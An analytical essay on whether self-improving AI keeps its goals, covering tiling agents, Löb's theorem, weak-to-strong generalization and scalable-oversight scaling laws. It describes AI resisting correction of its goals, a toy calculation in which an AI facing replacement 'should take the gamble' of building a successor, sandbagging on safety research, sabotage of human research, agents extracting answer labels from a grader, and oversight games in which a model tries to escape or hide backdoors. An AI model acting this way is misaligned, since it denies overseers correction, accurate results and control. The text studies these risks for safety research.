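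In their example, an AI plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose ten games remain, and the AI would win six of them if it kept its goal but only one if it stopped caring about winning. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the change.

| How the agent judges the future | Score for keeping its goal | Score for typing the command | What it does |
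|---|---|---|---|
| By its future utility function ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| By its current one, assuming it will play as before ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| By its current one, predicting how it will really play ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent fails because it lets its future self score its own actions. In the worst case, that future self would care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself, but might damage itself by accident.

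Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it and how, and that its surroundings don't react to its modifications. When they do react, the agent can benefit from changing a goal. For example, a blackmailer who can read an AI's code won't threaten it if it is indifferent to the threat, so the AI might gain by making itself indifferent. Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the program that reports the results, because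 that changes the utility function's input, not the function itself.

### Trusting a successor too capable to predict

A realistic agent has to predict how its successor will behave, but it can't predict each action, because then it would already be as capable as the successor. In a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, Benja Fallenstein and Soares call this limit the Vingean principle and call reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection".

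People already do something similar. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov. But they had studied how it searched, so they were justified in believing that it was trying to win.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to make this kind of trust exact for agents that act only on proofs. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each version approves a next version with the same important properties, as one tile follows another across a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs to prove a general statement:

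for every action b, if the successor proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

If an agent and its successor use the same proof system, T, the agent must prove in T that T's own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this impossible for any useful agent. Under the theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T proves P. Let P be "pressing this button is safe". If T proves that its own proofs about the button can be trusted, it also proves that the button is safe, whatever the button does. A consistent system therefore can't, in general, prove its own soundness. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an AI about to rewrite itself couldn't affirm even its current reasoning.

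A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is sound, but if agents relied on this, each successor would be able to prove less than its predecessor, which is at odds with self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each has a proof that justifies activating the next and proving power never falls below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

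This obstacle may not matter much in practice. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, and studied proofs because they were the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It also sketches the first tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

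The simplest result covers an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. If its reward depends only on its outward behavior, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent never has to trust a later self, because it settles every decision in advance.

An agent that makes each decision separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red with probability r, pressing red is worth $5r on average and pressing green is worth $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two-thirds. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is better overall,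 each of its actions also looks at least as good. They admit this amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their results don't yet explain why an agent should trust a smarter successor.

### Checking each change

An AI could instead test each proposed successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no fully automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any test that always reaches a verdict, there is an update that runs the test on itself, then works badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

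An AI could avoid bad updates by accepting only those that come with a valid proof of improvement, though Moser and colleagues show that it would then miss infinitely many good ones. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin recommends requiring such proofs from systems that modify themselves, given progress in verification and language models. This is difficult to do for values because a proof needs an exact statement of what to preserve. An AI could prove that its successor contains an exact copy of its reward model, but not that the reward model will judge new situations as people would wish, because nobody has written those wishes down as a formula.

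Successors can also get worse gradually without any trick. Moser and colleagues describe a program that can solve, say, ten tasks, but all too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks. A test of values could miss losses in the same way if the harm appeared only after the test ended. An occasional longer test would reveal them.

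Self-modification can also damage an AI's ability to learn. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied agents that edit themselves whenever an edit raises their immediate utility. They measured a model family's capacity by the largest number of examples it can fit under every possible labeling. A family with more capacity can fit its training data better, but it can also fit noise. They proved that learning guarantees that hold for any data distribution survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model family the agent could reach. Without that limit, edits that each look rational can make a learnable task unlearnable.

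Their remedy is a "two-gate" rule, which accepts an edit only if it passes both of these tests:

new error on validation data ≤ old error on validation data − (2ε + τ)

capacity of the new model's family ≤ K(m).

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and K(m) is a cap that depends on the number of training examples, m. The rule uses 2ε because the old model's measured error could be too high by ε and the new model's too low by ε. If ε is 0.01 and τ is 0.02, measured error must fall by at least 0.04, and true error then very probably falls by at least 0.02. A system that starts with a true error of 0.30 and can't get below 0.10 will therefore accept at most ten edits.

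In one simulation, an agent that followed the rule ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept expanding. Very large networks often generalize well without a guarantee, so losing one doesn't mean that learning will fail. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk accumulates over hundreds of self-edits.

The theory applies to predictors in general, including a learnt utility function, which Millidge wants to see grow along with the rest of the AI. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the cap on capacity grow with the square root of m, so doubling a reward model's capacity would take four times as many human judgements. Even then, the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the validation data and that the labels are right. The rule would not remove a bias that the raters share, and the guarantee would not cover situations that only a more capable successor could reach.

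### When preservation freezes a mistake

An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any errors in it. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specified the original utility function wrongly, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. It would also want to stop learning its values if that learning works by replacing its utility function. This is a difficulty for Millidge's argument, which requires the learning to continue.

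Whether an agent wants to keep learning depends on what its goal is. Suppose an AI has to build either a quiet park or a lively one. It can build now, or first retrain itself on a survey that it expects to favor the quiet park with 60% probability. If its utility function simply gives the quiet park 6 and the lively one 4, building the quiet park now scores 6. Retraining first would score

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2,

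because there is a 40% chance that its retrained self would build the park it now likes less. A realistic agent would skip the survey, and might remove its own retraining procedure.

Now suppose its goal is to build whichever park people want, and success is worth 10. Building the quiet park now is worth 6 on average. If the survey is reliable, waiting for it is worth 10, so the AI has a reason to keep learning. Its goal stays fixed while its beliefs about what people want improve. This same desire might let an AI repair its values as well as its skills, but it has to be the right desire. An AI whose goal was to build whatever the survey favored could do just as well by rigging the survey, and it would preserve that goal too.

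An agent with a vague goal has less to preserve. In a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. He gave the example of a chess program whose makers also want it to play checkers, so it has to decide how much each game matters. If its training never made it choose between them, a successor could spend 90% of its time on chess, or 10%, and be faithful to the original either way. But once a successor had written one of these preferences into an exact utility function, it would have a reason to defend it. The same could happen to a goal such as "be helpful and honest" when the two conflict, or when a change in the AI's concepts leaves part of its goal undefined.

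Today's language models may not have goals definite enough to defend in this way. An agent told to write a better version of itself may do so without checking what goals the new version will have.

### Would an AI hold back from improving itself?

An AI that wants to preserve its goals may not know how. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would then have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people do.

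He imagines an AI rewarded for producing paperclips. During training it made them by bending metal, and it came to value bending rather than paperclips. It could train a successor on the same reward, but the successor might discover that casting makes more paperclips and come to value casting. The successor would be better at earning the reward, but by the first AI's standard it would be a dangerous failure that will take metal away from bending. The first AI can easily copy the reward, but the goal it actually learnt is spread through its weights, and it may be no better than people at finding it there.

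According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which AIs become able to recognize this risk, improve themselves, and align a successor. He thinks they will probably gain these abilities in that order, because recognizing the risk is part of understanding what improvement involves, and there are many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned. AIs would therefore stop at roughly human level until they had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it first. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, AIs wouldn't need to pause, but people would probably have solved it already.

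Some improvements carry little of this risk, such as running on faster chips, gathering more data or making copies. Salib objects that copies may compete if each wants to be the one that shapes the world, and that a large enough increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. An AI could limit these risks by keeping backups, testing small changes and deleting its copies after each task. Salib's objections are reasons for care, but they seem too weak to stop an AI from improving well past human level.

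Holding back may also be the riskier choice. If an AI values its current prospects at S, and a successor that shared its goals would achieve something worth G, it should build the successor when

p · G > S,

where p is the chance that the successor will share its goals (counting a successor with other goals as worth nothing). With p at 30% and G at 100, an AI whose prospects are worth 50 should wait. If its developers are about to replace it, its prospects might fall to 10, and it should take the gamble.

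A general pause also requires nearly every AI to take part. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 99% chance of taking part, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. Salib suggests that AIs could coordinate better than people, for instance by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research on more capable systems. The covert underperformance that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, however, was on safety research.

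So far there is no sign of the plateau. People at Anthropic and elsewhere are using AI to speed up the work of building its successors. Salib could reply that he predicted a plateau only if the choice were left to AIs, and that these systems may not yet have goals to protect. But in that case, AI can contribute a great deal to self-improvement before it has goals that self-improvement could threaten.

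Even if Salib is right about the incentives, the pause protects people only while it lasts. An AI that learns to align successors to itself preserves its own values, which may not be the ones people intended. If simple goals are easier to pass on, the pause might also be shortest for AIs with the simplest goals, and an AI that cared about everything people care about would have to be the most cautious.

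### Does a good start reinforce itself?

Goal preservation could also work in people's favor. An AI that is mostly aligned, and knows it has sometimes been wrong, could use its growing abilities to look for its own weaknesses, avoid situations it can't handle and ask people for help. Each version would then be better aligned than the last. Alignment researchers call a region of good-enough starting points a "basin of attraction", because systems that start inside it move toward the intended values, as water runs to the bottom of a bowl.

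In Everitt and colleagues' theorem, a realistic agent keeps its utility function unchanged, so a small error in that function neither grows nor shrinks. This doesn't establish that such a basin exists. The basin argument is therefore strongest for an AI that wants people to correct it, and weak for one that has only learnt a good approximation of human values.

The same process can reinforce bad initial values. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that some people become kinder as they gain knowledge and maturity, but points out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may not. An AI with the wrong goal would likewise get better at pursuing it, hiding it and passing it on.

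A toy model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the gap between an AI's values and the intended ones changes with each generation according to

next gap = (current gap)².

A gap of exactly 1 stays the same, smaller gaps shrink and larger ones grow. An AI that starts at 0.9 has a gap of about 0.19 after four generations, while one that starts at 1.1 has a gap of about 4.6. Optimists expect the basin to be wide enough that ordinary training will land inside it. Yudkowsky doubts there is an easy basin to find. If there is an edge, two AIs that start close to it on opposite sides could look almost identical in every test before the first self-improvement.

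## Can training and oversight keep values in step with fast-growing abilities?

An AI's values can fail to keep up with its abilities even if those values never change. Suppose a surgical AI's world model learns to distinguish unconscious patients from patients who are awake but paralysed. If its utility function doesn't include that distinction, it will score the two outcomes equally, and the AI will use whichever drug is cheaper, the anaesthetic or the paralytic.

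Millidge therefore thinks that any workable scheme must let the utility function gain capacity along with the world model. Otherwise, the agent reaches a limit in how well it can model utility and, he expects, eventually a limit in its capabilities, though the surgical AI might well keep getting better at surgery. He also wonders whether a utility function can no longer be stable once it reaches a certain capacity, but he leaves the question open.

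### Growth, correction and drift

Growth would probably happen in a repeated cycle. The AI reaches situations that its reward model has never scored, and people judge a sample of them. Developers then train a new reward model on the old and new judgements. They start from the latest version of the main network so that the reward model has that network's latest concepts. The policy then trains against the new reward model and reaches more new situations.

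Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of RLHF on a controlled benchmark in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization tended to decrease from one round to the next, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But some ways of choosing the starting policy for each round often failed to undo damage from early rounds. Self-improvement could have the same problem, because each version usually builds on the one before it.

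Developers could also keep correcting an AI after deployment, as Millidge hopes. Byrnes points out that an AI that never stops learning will correct many of its misgeneralized goals by itself. If a wrong goal makes an action look good, the agent takes the action, gets a poor reward and learns from it. An agent that kept learning in CoinRun would soon have found that running past the coin brought no reward.

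Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions, such as an AI copying itself, and for actions that alter the correction, such as editing its own reward function. An agent may also deliberately avoid situations that would show it was wrong. This kind of learning corrects the AI only toward its reward, which may not match what people intended. For example, a penalty for lying also penalizes getting caught. In a debate with a critic, Byrnes agreed that it was hopeless to look for a reward function that could reliably judge an AI's behavior all the way to superintelligence.

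Continued learning can also spoil good values. Millidge mentions that some experiences, or random drift from noise, could make an aligned AI misaligned. He adds that an agent may overgeneralize from its success, predict high reward even for bad states, and get worse as a result.

A toy calculation shows how quickly small shifts add up. If each retraining moves an AI's values about one unit up or down a scale at random, they will typically end up about 10 units from their starting point after 100 rounds. A steady shift of half a unit per round in one direction would add 50 units. If outside judges removed a fifth of the accumulated shift in every round, the random part would level off at about 1.7 units and the steady part at about 2.5, though judges can only remove shifts they recognize.

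### Learning from a weaker supervisor

To study what happens when an AI knows more than the people judging it, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the people. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels, then had it label new examples and trained a much stronger student on those labels. A third model, as strong as the student but trained on correct labels, showed the best result one could expect. Their measure was

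performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap.

On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for giving confident answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

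Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this difference as an open question. Values may be harder than facts to learn from a weak supervisor, although the language benchmarks also included questions about ethics. Part of the problem may have been that the students hadn't focused on the right concepts. When the researchers first trained them on the text of the chatbot conversations, without labels showing which answers people preferred, the share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points.

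The experiment that most resembles self-improvement used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. The chain helped with chess puzzles, helped a little on language benchmarks in early tests, and didn't help with reward modelling.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learnt the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future AIs to imitate because they learn from so much human writing. The students had probably also seen human-level answers to similar questions in their original training, whereas a superhuman AI would have no examples of superhuman work.

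Later theory supports the idea that weak supervision mostly draws out what a strong model already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this account for networks that learn a reward. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model for too long. If that idea is right, weak supervision should work best for values that an AI has already learnt about from human writing. It is less clear what it could draw out about situations that no person has considered.

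Even familiar values may not carry over to new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion weights (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion (the weak teachers). They then tested the students on other collections of human preferences about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Students that did well on their original collection often did poorly on the others. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the performance gap between weak and strong models on its original collection, which was possible only because the gap was tiny. The same student did worse than its weak teacher on another collection.

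Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing changes to the network's original internal representations. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one student was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on unfamiliar data. The method might be harder to use in a self-improving AI, which has to change its concepts to grow.

### Can AI do the supervising?

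AI could help find better ways to supervise AI. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

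That is a large improvement on the kind of task where the 2023 students had done worst. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been noise.

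The agents also had help that people overseeing a superhuman AI would lack. They could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels. Some agents extracted correct labels from the server by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of the ways the agents cheated.

In a later experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had a weaker AI train a stronger one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes how they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and power-seeking, without making any of them significantly worse. It closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit in about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training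 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is good evidence that an AI can help align its successor, at least when the successor is only slightly more capable and people can already measure the failures. The paper's revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), dropped "reliably" from its title. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a self-improving AI would probably undergo.

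Many questions about alignment cannot be scored automatically. Bowkis and Buhl (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when AI agents research these questions, their work is likely to contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pushes an agent toward work that its reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a draft contains 100 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. After two rounds of review, about one obvious mistake and eight subtle ones remain. More AI reviewers may not help much, because models with the same weights or training data tend to make the same mistakes.

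### How oversight weakens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings for a game are E_G and E_H, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

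A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent in that game wins about one time in 11. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability to see whether greater ability helps the Guard or the Houdini more. They then estimated how often oversight with the best number of intermediate steps would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from greater ability |
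|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Guard |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

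Oversight can proceed in intermediate steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard (the overseer) has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini (the model it oversees) of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. If the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, overseeing it in one step works 9% of the time. Two steps work 25% of the time and four steps 33%, but eight steps work only 27% of the time because every step has to succeed. Without the Guard's 400-point advantage, a single step is best, and it works about 1% of the time.

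The experiments measured only single steps, and the researchers calculated the results for chains. They also used fairly simple games and told the models to deceive. An AI that sincerely misunderstands what people value wouldn't try to deceive its overseer, so it might be easier to correct, though its mistakes could be harder to recognize. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real AI systems, but they show that a chain of small steps can't fix a form of oversight that already favors the system being overseen.

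### Three reasons for optimism

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes considers the argument that an AI's values might survive open-ended learning because people will stay involved and judge each new option as it appears. He answers that this works today because AIs can't yet select good ideas and build on them without people, but developers will eventually create AIs that can. He also thinks that AIs can't multiply the productivity of alignment research tenfold until they have this dangerous ability, so he considers it a mistake to rely on them to make the ability safe. The Claude agents weaken that objection, but so far only for problems that can be scored automatically.

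Another reason for optimism is that an AI's good motives might last even if it learns without supervision, because it would use its inventiveness only on the problems people gave it. Byrnes doubts that developers can ensure this and thinks it wouldn't be enough for a good future. An AI that only carried out people's wishes would, for instance, help with the dangerous virus research that some governments fund. An AI that tried to change the officials' minds would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get simply by learning what they prefer. This objection limits Millidge's argument, but it concerns what people should want from an AI. An AI that faithfully helped with bad research would still be doing what they intended.

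The last reason is that developers can do better than Ev, the demigod in Byrnes's story, by looking inside an AI, trying to give it an explicit goal, and supervising it as it works. Byrnes agrees that supervision helps but doesn't think testing an AI before release can give much confidence. He compares the problem to predicting how someone's values will change over decades, which is much harder than predicting how they will answer one question. A goal built from concepts the AI has already learnt would also have to survive every later change to those concepts, and no historical precedent shows how that might go. Byrnes leans pessimistic but is unsure.

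### When repairs take longer than a generation

Most of these methods need time, and a repair that fits between yearly generations won't fit between monthly ones.

Suppose every repair takes three months, the first generation of an AI lasts 12 months, and each later generation is 20% shorter than the one before. The last column of the table shows how many successors arrive before developers can repair a flaw they notice on a generation's first day.

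| Generation | How long it lasts | Successors before the repair is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 0 |
| 7 | 3.1 months | 0 |
| 8 | 2.5 months | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 months | 2 |
| 12 | 1.0 month | 3 |
| 14 | 0.7 months | 10 |

For almost four years, developers fix every flaw in time. Only about nine months later, ten generations of AI can inherit a flaw before anyone fixes it. A long record of successful repairs would therefore give little warning that repairs were about to fall behind.

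AI would probably speed up repairs too. If each generation made repairs 10% faster, developers would first fall behind at generation 13 instead of generation 8. If repairs sped up as much as everything else, developers would never fall behind. Chen and colleagues worry that repairs will speed up less, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, which get easier feedback. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some serious failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so testing each fix would take much longer.

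Faster generations also mean more chances for oversight to fail. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if each round of oversight had the same chance, p, of failing permanently:

rounds until there is a 50% chance of having lost control = ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1%, this is about 69 rounds. That would take 69 years at one round a year, but less than six years at one a month.

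Developers could avoid falling behind by finishing each repair before starting the next generation, but this would slow them down and cost them money. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving people better tools to monitor the research. But the paper notes that a company able to provide enough oversight may still decide it costs too much.
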